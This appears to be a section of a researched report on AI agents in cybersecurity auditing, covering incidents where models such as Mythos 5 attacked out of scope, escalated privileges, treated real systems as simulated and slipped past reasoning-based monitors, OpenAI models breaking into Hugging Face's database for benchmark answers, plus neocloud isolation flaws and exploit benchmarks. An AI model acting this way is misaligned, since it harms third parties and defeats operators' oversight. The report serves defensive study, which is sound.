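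*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. An operator therefore can't make an agent safe just by asking it whether its next action is acceptable.

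Newer models still have this problem. When Anthropic recreated a test whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the test's design makes it hard to know how concerning the 30% figure is. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

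An organisation cannot use these results to estimate how often an agent would misbehave in a cloud audit. AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is more reassuring for source-code review than for a live audit, in which the operator does tell the model to attack something. However, commercial products normally run with the developer's safeguards switched on. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed.

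### Precautions for a live audit

In its account of the cloud exercise, AISI directs defenders to a 2026 guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities*. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* summarises the guidance. The NCSC wants organisations to first choose a goal and check that AI would serve it better than other security measures. It considers installing updates and preventing unauthorised access more important for most organisations than searching for zero-days.

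Finding more flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for ranking and fixing them. The NCSC therefore advises concentrating on weaknesses that attackers can exploit. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers in 2025, while the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities added about 400. Some of the 400 may date from earlier years, so the figures do not give an exact rate, but they suggest that attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws.

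Other questions concern the model's access and the data it handles. An organisation should consider:

- what permissions the model will have, and whether it can reach production;
- how well a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, separates the model from everything else;
- what information could leak, and how long the AI company keeps it;
- where a hosted model runs, and which country's laws apply.

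The NCSC recommends starting with the systems outsiders can reach, which makes sense for an organisation that does not know what it exposes to the internet. AISI's exercise instead began inside the platform, an approach that shows how much damage an intruder could do after getting in. The NCSC also recommends having both AI and people verify the results.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar but more practical advice in *Frontier AI* (2026). It recommends running the model in a sandbox and limiting what it can do, ideally by giving it access only to a test or development environment. The model should have its own account, with only the permissions it needs. The centre also warns that using a hosted model may send source code and other sensitive information to the vendor.

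An agent working in a live environment may reveal more than the code its operator meant to share. In April 2026, AISI reported placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the model runs on another company's servers, such details may also be sent to that company.

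Restricting the agent's permissions is useful, but an organisation cannot rely on it alone. In the cloud exercise, AISI's agent began with an ordinary researcher's permissions and found a way to gain more, defeating one of the controls under test. This did no damage because the staging copy was independent of production and held no real data. A live audit needs a similar outer barrier that keeps working even if the agent defeats every control inside it.

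*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke. The guidance covers test environments, not production systems where agents operate.

A shutdown procedure helps only if someone notices the problem. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the out-of-scope behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No system monitored the test itself in real time. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief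 technology officer, as saying that detection after an incident "will not be enough".

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI has since tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. By October, AISI was able to resume most of the paused tests. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which was previously standard in AISI's cyber tests.

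Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, would have done so reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 given each result without the preceding reasoning were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A monitor may therefore do better if it judges an agent's actions and their results without relying on the agent's explanation.

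An organisation can also have a person approve every action, as AISI did in its third method. That is practical for a short session with a skilled researcher, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The person also sees one action at a time and may approve several that look harmless without realising their combined effect.

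## Finding known vulnerabilities in rented GPU clusters

Companies that train or run AI models often rent the hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, handle most of the computation, and a fast internal network joins the GPU servers into a cluster. Neoclouds are providers that specialise in renting out these clusters. Their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

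ClusterMAX is SemiAnalysis's rating of neoclouds for prospective customers. From April to July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, and Nanos and colleagues published the security findings on 30 August. The auditors worked as tenants on clusters that the providers had supplied for testing. They credit their results to experience with such clusters, public vulnerability descriptions (some more than three years old) and a large token budget for the latest models.

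In earlier rounds of security testing, the team mostly checked whether software was up to date. In 2026, it gave providers free full audits. It also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the design that a tenant can't see, such as how a provider updates firmware, the low-level software built into a device.

### Two basic checks

The simpler check is whether the installed version of a program is older than the version that fixed a known vulnerability. SemiAnalysis compiles a list of minimum safe versions from vendors' security bulletins, updates it daily, and offers a free program that compares the versions installed on a cluster with the list. The program is a small rule-based scanner, and the comparison needs no language model.

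In one example, an unnamed provider failed all four version checks, which covered GPU software, two container programs and the firmware of network cards. Microsoft's Azure passed all four. In another environment that the auditors tested, however, Azure's GPU driver was older than the minimum, so a large provider can evidently keep one service current and let another fall behind.

The other check is whether a protective setting is in place. For example, the network should let a tenant's machines reach each other but hide them from everyone else's. vCluster's *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* shows that the SemiAnalysis criteria include both kinds of check, covering patched versions of Nvidia's container software and separate network partitions for each tenant.

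Settings are harder to check than versions because no bulletin lists the right value for every cluster, and the documentation can be poor. Patel, Chen and Nishball complained in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (March 2025) that Nvidia had published little about the security keys for InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters, and that few people in the industry understood them. A provider could therefore leave out an important key without ignoring any warning.

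Only a few of the neoclouds in the 2026 audit had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others updated their software on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

### What one tenant could see of another

The auditors found four types of weakness.

| Type of finding | Where the weakness was | What a tenant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible information about other tenants | Hardware-management networks, ordinary and high-speed networks, storage, monitoring dashboards | Learn who else used the system and what they were running |
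| Escape from containers or virtual machines | Outdated software on shared servers | Take control of the machine underneath and threaten its other users |
| Readable data of other tenants | Badly configured Kubernetes services | Read private data, including traffic to AI models that serve the public |
| Code running across tenants | Outdated software combined with weak separation | Act inside another tenant's system |

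One provider gave each tenant a dashboard with charts of that tenant's machines. The auditors' dashboard also showed a machine that belonged to someone else. The provider fixed the display, but the dashboard still fetched its data with a credential that could read every tenant's records.

The auditors could use that credential to read logs and measurements from banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The records showed how busy each tenant's GPUs were, what its projects were called, how many requests its AI models received and how its firewalls were performing. The auditors don't list any model files or customer documents among what they saw, but an intruder could use the logs and measurements to choose a target. The auditors reported the problem immediately, and the provider fixed it within a week.

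The auditors could also see too much on the high-speed networks. On one cluster, they could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. They stopped the test there and told the provider which keys to change. On another cluster, they could see 80 machines, but their own four could not communicate with one another. The same settings had broken both the service and the separation between tenants.

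InfiniBand networks are difficult to secure when tenants rent whole machines. Oracle, which offers such rentals, explains that the software managing the network runs on the same network as the customers' machines. A customer with full control of a machine could send false management traffic or try to overload the system.

The provider with the 80 visible machines blamed one missing key on its rush to hand over the cluster, which had not finished its checks for production use. Paying customers might therefore have received a safer cluster than the auditors did. Advance notice can also have the opposite effect, giving auditors a safer cluster than ordinary customers get. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) reported in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* that providers in the previous round had received the criteria in advance, and that some hurried to patch critical vulnerabilities they had just learned about from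 the auditors.

### An old flaw in container software

The auditors also tested for NVIDIAScape, a flaw in software that lets containers use Nvidia's GPUs. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had found the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and Nvidia announced a fix in July 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, a malicious container could use the flaw to take full control of the host machine, and might then steal data and AI models from every customer on the same hardware.

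EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave the sites in a European research computing network one week to install the fix, apply another protection or remove the software. Sites that did nothing risked suspension. About a year later, the SemiAnalysis auditors could still use the flaw to escape from containers at multiple neoclouds.

Their test recorded that the escape had worked and collected some facts about the machine. In these cases, the container was inside a virtual machine, so the auditors gained control of the virtual machine but not of the physical server beneath it. They did not try to break out further. In their summary, they also report escaping from virtual machines on shared servers, but they don't describe there in comparable detail how far those escapes went.

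### Why one layer of separation is not enough

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, such as one outdated program or one wrong setting, immediately exposes one tenant to another. Their examples include:

- containers as the only barrier between tenants on the same server;
- a Kubernetes control plane that all tenants share;
- storage for every tenant on one undivided network;
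- servers that pass from one customer to the next without a clean installation.

The harm an intruder can do with NVIDIAScape depends on whether each tenant has its own virtual machine. If so, an intruder who escapes from a container gains control of a machine that holds only that tenant's work. Otherwise, the same escape gives direct access to other tenants' work.

A provider can limit the damage by adding different kinds of barriers. Wiz considers a well-hardened virtual machine suitable for separating tenants in any service, however complex, but considers containers usually adequate only for services with a simple interface. A GPU cloud lets customers run any program, which makes its interface about as complex as possible, so containers alone are a poor choice for it.

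NVIDIA's own guidance also recommends stronger separation. *Workload Isolation* says that each virtual machine running a tenant's work should belong to that tenant alone, and that tenants must not share a Kubernetes cluster they can send requests to. Tenants may share a physical server if virtual machines separate them. For a different product, NVIDIA describes a stricter arrangement in which outside organisations typically get dedicated clusters and share no network, computing or storage resources. This arrangement costs more because one tenant's idle hardware can't serve another.

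A second layer of protection helps less if both layers are likely to fail at the same time. If each layer has an exploitable flaw one week in 20, and the flaws occur independently, both layers are open in only one week in 400. But a provider that forgets to update its container software may also forget to update its virtual machines, and then the flaws overlap and the second layer can add little protection.

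Tenants may also be able to tamper with the barrier that is supposed to contain them. Many neoclouds separate tenants using network cards that contain a small computer of their own. By default, Nvidia's cards treat whoever administers the server as trusted. That person is an employee in a company's own data centre, but is often the tenant in a rented cluster.

The auditors checked only a handful of providers for this problem and found it on at least one server. A provider that wipes the server between customers may not notice tampering with the card, because the card keeps its own software. The auditors recommend restricting tenants' access to the card and reinstalling its software.

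### The cluster where one tenant could run code in another

The most serious case involved vCluster, a program that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. The provider gave tenants their own control planes but ran their containers on shared servers and shared some components of the underlying cluster. The auditors could see the names of other tenants' projects and details of the hardware while logged in to their own account, so they investigated further.

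All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date. The provider had not properly enforced a rule to block network traffic that was not explicitly allowed. A management service on every server was reachable from the internet. These weaknesses gave an attacker three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its system.

The auditors developed one of the three attacks in an afternoon. They asked the provider for a second tenant account and demonstrated the attack on it, so they did not need to attack a real customer.

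One of the real tenants on the cluster was an inference provider, a company that runs AI models and sells access to them. An intruder could have read what its users sent to the models. Nanos and colleagues add that an intruder might also have been able to change the replies. Some users connect these models to coding agents that carry out instructions without asking for approval, so an altered reply could have compromised the computer of someone who may never have heard of the neocloud where the problem began. The auditors did not test this last possibility.

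In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) argue that neoclouds and inference providers have since become targets for intruders. Their list of recent incidents includes a breach at the inference provider Fireworks that affected Uber and the software companies Cursor and Notion. That breach may not have involved weaknesses like those in the audit.

### vCluster's reply

The company behind vCluster replied on 10 September in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It accepts the technical findings but blames the provider for using the program against its advice. It says that teams within one company can share servers, but that a neocloud selling to outsiders should give each tenant private servers and a separate network. *Certified Stacks*, part of vCluster's documentation, makes the same distinction between trusted and untrusted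 tenants.

The reply is convincing about what the provider should have been doing in 2026, but less so about the original decision. vCluster itself says the private-server option became generally available only in August 2025. The provider's software was more than two years old, so it had probably built the cluster before then. It could still have chosen a different product, or moved its tenants once the option arrived.

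CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, once separated its tenants in a similar way, but later gave each tenant a separate Kubernetes cluster. Patel and colleagues described this change in March 2025 and warned against relying on containers alone, because researchers kept finding new ways to escape from them, including through a critical flaw that Wiz had discovered in September 2024. Other neoclouds thus had a public warning more than a year before the 2026 audit.

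vCluster also has a product to sell. Its reply recommends its private-server option and advertises another of its products for setting up the machines. In June, vCluster (2026) had promoted the fact that one of SemiAnalysis's security criteria calls for "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". The auditor and the software company therefore both gain when neoclouds worry about separation. This doesn't make the case less credible, since vCluster confirmed a finding that embarrassed one of its own users, but its agreement is not a fully independent check.

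### Disclosure and disputes

Nanos and colleagues say they reported all their findings to every provider that had supplied a cluster. They explained how to reproduce each problem, fix it and check the repair. They gave providers 90 days before publication, and all met the deadline. The auditors verified some repairs themselves and relied on the provider's written confirmation for the others.

The provider with the leaking dashboard fixed the leak in less than a week, but the one using vCluster needed several reminders over a few months before it updated the program and followed the recommended design. vCluster's developer says SemiAnalysis brought it in to help before publication.

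When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, the auditors told its current and prospective customers and investors about the problem. They say this always ended well. This tactic gives a small research firm influence over a reluctant provider, but more people also learn the details of a weakness that may still be unfixed.

In April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a published sentence about endpoints visible on the provider's network. The team said that the wording could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the date of the test from December to November.

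SemiAnalysis had good reason to keep a true statement about a past test, but readers also needed to know about the repair. The dispute appears to concern the network with 532 visible hostnames and endpoints. If so, at least one example in the August article comes from a 2025 test, not the April-to-July round.

Neoclouds have few formal ways to learn about flaws early. The auditors know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outside researchers to report flaws. Nvidia has a programme for telling cloud providers about some vulnerabilities before the public announcement. SemiAnalysis reports that Vultr joined the programme after feedback in an earlier round.

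Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, responded to the August article that rogue AI agents might try to take over a neocloud "to run more copies". *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he also urges companies with strong cyber models to help neoclouds defend themselves.

### How far to trust the results

SemiAnalysis earns money from this subject. Its August article promoted a larger set of ratings published on 23 September, and it sells subscriptions that include a dashboard of neocloud data. It also invites licensing enquiries and partnership proposals on its rating site. In 2025, Patel and colleagues stated that no client's payments depended on the ratings. That addresses favouritism between providers, but a firm that sells ratings still benefits if customers believe it is dangerous to choose a neocloud without them.

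The article names few providers, which protects their customers but prevents outsiders from checking most of the cases. It also doesn't report how many of the 25 providers had each type of weakness, so readers can't estimate precisely how common each type is. In the title, SemiAnalysis calls "most" neoclouds bad at security, but it extensively tested only 25 of the 323 providers it tracks.

Other accounts suggest that the problem extends beyond a few cases. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work. He said some lacked a basic understanding of how to separate tenants. This is one customer's opinion, but Cyprus Mail's *AI growth exposes weaknesses in neocloud infrastructure* (2026) reports that a study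 of 50 neoclouds by the research firm Omdia found gaps in networking and security expertise, with 43% of the providers looking for engineers and specialists to fill urgent shortages. Neither source tested clusters for particular flaws.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that neoclouds had serious weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that language models were responsible for finding them. An ordinary program can check versions, and an experienced engineer could have recognised many of the wrong settings. Both network findings required only a standard set of diagnostic tools.

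The auditors built proofs of concept to show providers that known flaws could be exploited. They wrote most of the code by hand or with help from three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, partly because commercial models refused many of the requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped plan the work and judged whether the code worked as intended. DeepSeek V4 was more willing to help, but it sometimes reported nonexistent flaws or wrote code that failed to reproduce the intended behaviour.

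It is unknown how much the models contributed to the findings, because nobody audited the same clusters without them. The earlier ClusterMAX rounds don't provide a fair comparison, since SemiAnalysis expanded its security testing at the same time as the models improved. A team that spends four months testing more thoroughly will probably find more with or without AI. The models may have helped most with speed. The auditors thank "/goal", apparently a coding agent's command, for letting them build the cross-tenant demonstration in an afternoon, but they don't estimate how long it would have taken by hand.

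## How much public vulnerability descriptions help

SemiAnalysis found known vulnerabilities in rented clusters by matching public descriptions to the software running on them. Other researchers have measured how much such descriptions help an agent by comparing its runs with and without them.

### What a description contains

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) quotes the CVE description of a flaw in a WordPress plugin for online courses. The description lists the affected versions (all those up to 2.7.0), the cause (a missing permission check) and the risk (someone who has not logged in could change or delete data), but it does not explain how to carry out the attack. A vendor's security bulletin usually adds practical details, such as which version contains the fix and what customers can do until they install it.

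A model can use a public vulnerability description to recognise affected software, decide whether the flaw matters in a particular deployment, and test whether an intruder could exploit it. An ordinary scanner can compare names and versions, so a model adds more by judging relevance and testing. Testing is slow for people. Zhu and colleagues typically needed 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability to set up the application and reproduce the attack.

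A public description alone is a poor basis for judging a vulnerability's severity. Reviewing earlier research, Goldberg and Engelberg note that descriptions often lack the context needed to judge severity, and that models overestimate the risk when asked to set priorities from the text alone. According to Risky Bulletin's *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs*, companies that built scanners and dashboards on the data NIST used to add must now find it elsewhere or produce it themselves. A model could extract some of that data from the descriptions.

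### Early tests with and without the description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 known vulnerabilities in websites, container software and Python packages. The agents could browse and search the web, use a terminal, and write and run code. When given the public description of each vulnerability, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). The other nine models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

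The 87% is the share of vulnerabilities that GPT-4 exploited at least once in five tries. A single try with the description succeeded 40% of the time.

Without the description, GPT-4 had trouble both finding the flaws and exploiting them. It correctly identified five of the 15 but could exploit only one of those five. Part of the description's benefit may have come from other web pages, because the agent had web search and the description gave it something specific to search for.

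Zhu and colleagues built a larger test from 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. In every run, the agent received the address of a working copy of the application and a list of eight acceptable goals, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator. In some runs, it also received the public description of the vulnerability. The agents used GPT-4o and had five attempts at each application.

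The size of the benefit is unclear because the paper reports conflicting figures. Its results section gives a best success rate of 13% without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description.

One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description. When it wasn't directed to a particular flaw, it sometimes found one that was easier to exploit, which counted as a success because the test accepted any route to one of the eight goals. An auditor who asks an agent to check only for published flaws could miss an easier way in.

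Both tests used models that are now far out of date. The second benchmark has also changed. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on security agents that revise themselves, used version 2.1 of the benchmark, so later scores may not be comparable with the 2025 figures.

### Giving the agent more than a description

*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, with several difficulty levels that vary how much help the agent gets. In the main task, the agent receives a description of the vulnerability and the source code from before the repair. At a harder level, it must search for flaws without the description, and at an easier one, it also receives information about the patch that fixed the flaw.

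Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, used part of that collection in a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent received:

- the source code and the compiled program;
- a description of the flaw;
- an input that triggers it.

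Wang and colleagues withheld the patch and blocked all websites except those for installing software. The agent then had two hours to turn the flaw into an attack that ran code without permission. The researchers ran the tests through programmes that give approved researchers access to models without the usual safety filters.

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities, or 17%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. The researchers had switched off standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they repeated the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

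These scores do not show how much the description contributed, because every model received the same material. They do show that most of the work can remain even with an input that triggers the flaw, since a crash is often easy to cause but hard to turn into control of a machine.

The agents also gained the forbidden access by using flaws other than the one described to them, Mythos Preview another 69 times and GPT-5.5 another 90 times. Usually they came across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, they judged the supplied flaw unusable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues did not count these cases as successes, and they caution that the agents may already have known about some flaws in old software.

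Later work suggests that public descriptions are less essential. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had found 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and written working attacks for 948 of them, each giving an ordinary user full control, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The project cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,280 per attack. The attacks worked on common versions of Linux with several standard protections enabled, but only 21 gave full control of a hardened system that Google uses for a hacking contest.

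The best kernel result in the May benchmark was 22 out of 193, with descriptions and triggering inputs supplied and protections turned off. OpenAI's results are only loosely comparable, since it had a much larger budget and could choose from everything its models found. Still, a well-funded team can now find and exploit many kernel flaws before anyone has described them.

Newer benchmark scores need careful checking, because a model may have stolen the answers if its test environment had a way out to the internet. Nanos and colleagues describe how, in July, OpenAI models working on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solutions.

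### Deciding whether a described flaw matters

Most programs include packages that other people wrote. A scanner typically reports a known vulnerability whenever a program includes an affected version of a package, even if the program never uses the faulty part. Someone then has to work out whether the report matters.

In *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can decide if a known flaw in a package affects a project that uses it. They collected 75 cases from 35 popular open-source projects, with a median size of about 273,000 lines of code. The agent received a project's code and a CVE identifier, and had to look up the flaw on its own and find where the project used the package.

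Five people with experience in security and software engineering had labelled the cases, spending about half an hour on each. They judged that the flaw affected the project in 22 cases and did not in 53. In 38 of those 53, the project never reached the faulty code. In the other 15, the project did not contain the faulty code, or its settings or environment prevented an attack.

The table shows how two scanners and three of the nine models performed. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the models' counts are averages over three runs.

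| Tool | Affected projects recognised, out of 22 | False alarms, out of 53 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner | 17 | 45 | not reported |
| Trivy | 13 | 37 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 19 | about 6 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | about 2 | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 15 | about 5 | $0.08 |

The models removed most of the false alarms, and Opus 4.6 also identified more of the affected projects than either scanner. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but dismissed six real problems. A team that used GPT-5.5 to clear a long list of scanner reports would save a lot of time but might leave some exploitable flaws in place.

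Some scanners also check whether a program can reach the faulty code. On the 30 cases written in Go, adding this check to OSV-Scanner raised its accuracy from 27% to 47%. Another tool, govulncheck, could analyse only 19 of the 30 because it has to build the project first. Even if a program can reach the faulty code, an attacker may not be able to exploit it, because the program may reach that code only under conditions that never occur.

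Models were less reliable at explaining their verdicts. GPT-5.5 was right about whether the flaw affected the project in 89% of cases, but its full answer, including the reason for any dismissal, matched the experts' in only 78%. Shi and colleagues reviewed five of these disagreements, in which GPT-5.5 gave a setting as the reason and the experts gave unreachable code, and found both explanations valid in four.

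The test covers code and default settings but not a running deployment, so a project that the experts labelled safe may still be vulnerable at a company that has turned on an optional feature.

The four tests measured different tasks, and each gave the agent different material.

| Test | What the agent received | What it had to do | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | A working copy of the software, web search and, in some runs, the description | Exploit the flaw | 13 of 15 with the description, 1 of 15 without |
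| Zhu and colleagues | The application's address, eight goals and, in some runs, the description | Achieve any one goal | 25% with the description, 13% without, according to the results section |
| Wang and colleagues | Source code, compiled program, description and triggering input | Run code without permission | 157 of 898 |
| Shi and colleagues | A project's code, a CVE identifier and web search | Decide whether the flaw affects the project | 89% correct |

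### Old flaws in the training data and new ones outside it

A model may have read about a flaw during training. If so, a test that withholds the public description does not reliably show what the model can do without help.

Fang and colleagues could partly rule out memorisation, because 11 of their 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. With the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11, or 82%, which is close to its overall rate. Shi and colleagues checked whether models had memorised the discussions behind their cases and found no meaningful evidence that they had. Their experts' labels were not available online.

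The web application test is more exposed to this problem now than when it was released. All 40 of its flaws became public in May and June 2024. Current models have probably seen the descriptions in training, and perhaps published attacks too, so removing a description from the prompt no longer ensures that a model hasn't seen it.

What a model learned in training can help it audit old software. Some of the flaws in the neocloud audit had been public for more than three years, long enough for a model to have learned about them. But *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from the AI research group Epoch AI, contains nearly 79,000 new CVE records from June to November 2026. A model whose training data ended in May 2026 would know about almost none of them, so an agent needs an up-to-date list of known vulnerabilities.

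### The rise in published vulnerabilities

Epoch AI counts 17,223 CVE records in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-year the security association FIRST was projecting about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, 46% above its original forecast. The actual total passed the revised forecast in September and reached about 106,000 by the end of November.

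In August, however, Nanos and colleagues found little evidence that AI had changed vulnerability counts. They counted vulnerabilities per quarter in five pieces of software used on GPU clusters: Nvidia's GPU driver and its CUDA programming platform, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. They found no rise, though they had expected one, especially in the open-source programs, whose code anyone can search with a model. The Linux kernel was on course for a record number of vulnerabilities in August, but its June count had been close to the usual level, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

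Their main exception was Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Members' counts rose significantly compared with the previous year and with a control group. Nanos and colleagues were cautious about this result because members may want to publicise how many flaws they have fixed, and because researchers who run many comparisons will eventually find a significant one by chance. They also saw growth across Nvidia's and AMD's wider AI software, but thought heavier use and more frequent changes explained it better.

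The August finding applies only to the software examined. Across all CVE records, the monthly total by July was already more than two and a half times that of a year earlier. To exclude less reliable reports, Epoch AI (2026) separately counted only high and critical vulnerabilities from 21 major software makers and open-source projects. That count reached about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

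By the end of November, Nanos and colleagues had changed their tone. They included "Rising CVE Counts" in their article's subtitle and described the world as sleepwalking through the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. The monthly totals for September, October and November support the claim that counts were rising.

More records do not necessarily mean software has become less safe. The totals count flaws by when they were published, which may be years after a programmer created them. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase, but more people are also looking. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), the number of vulnerabilities reported across the code-hosting site GitHub quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled.

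The number of CVE records also depends on what qualifies for one. The Linux kernel's maintainers can issue a record for any fix that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, which includes many ordinary bugs. In July, they published 432 records in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

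The count can also lag behind discovery when people have to check each report. Nanos and colleagues point to Google's Chrome team, whose bug fixes rose steeply after it automated both discovery and repair. They suggest other projects may see a similar rise once they do the same.

### Embargoes and openness

Defenders can use a published description to decide what to update, but attackers can read it the same day and learn where to look on every system that nobody has updated yet.

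An embargo keeps a flaw secret, commonly for up to 90 days, while the vendor prepares a fix. Nanos and colleagues advise neoclouds to join Nvidia's early-notice programme so they can have an update ready when the flaw's description is published.

The case for an embargo is stronger when attackers act quickly and customers update slowly. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a November warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about attacks by AI agents on internet-connected services. The agents used familiar weaknesses and common tools, but they worked faster and more persistently, and at low cost.

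Nanos and colleagues go further and call it "trivial" for criminals to build an attack from a CVE description with open-weight models, because criminals can get around the models' safeguards. The May benchmark offers little support for calling it trivial. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 succeeded on only four of the 898 vulnerabilities, even with a triggering input. But newer open-weight models are more capable, and many flaws in web applications and cloud services are easier to exploit than the memory errors that make up most of that test.

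Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, doubts that secrecy helps with flaws found by AI. He considers them "pretty much by definition not secret" and calls handling them on a private list "a waste of time for everybody". Nanos and colleagues explain the reasoning. AI companies usually release a model to everyone at once, so if it can find a flaw that earlier models missed, several people may find it in the same week. A CVE record takes at least a week to appear. During an embargo, attackers with the same model could know about the flaw before most defenders do.

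The argument depends on how often separate searches find the same flaw. The May benchmark gives a rough indication of this for exploitation, but not for discovery. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 66 that GPT-5.5 failed on, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 29 that Mythos Preview failed on. Two people using different models may therefore find different flaws, and some flaws could stay secret for a while.

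Torvalds's argument is also weaker when only a few organisations have the model. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had helped identify more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, and Epoch AI notes that not all of them were public. An embargo could protect users of the affected software until others gained access to a similar model. Meanwhile, auditors outside the programme could not check for flaws that nobody had described to them.

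The volume of new records may change how defenders use vulnerability descriptions. According to SC Media, Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the internet company Akamai, told a security mailing list that reviewing and patching each Linux kernel flaw individually was becoming impractical. He suggested dealing with critical flaws as they emerge, or updating every machine once a week. Weekly updates would make it less important to judge each description correctly, but Schaumann acknowledged that they are difficult for large organisations with long testing procedures and contractual obligations.

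## Deciding which findings are real and serious

A finding can describe a system correctly and still not be worth an engineer's time. A scanner may report that a firewall rule admits traffic from any address, and the rule may really do so. The report is still of little use if:

- the resource is unused, for example because the rule protects no machine;
- an attacker cannot reach it;
- another control already protects it;
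- the owner exposed it on purpose.

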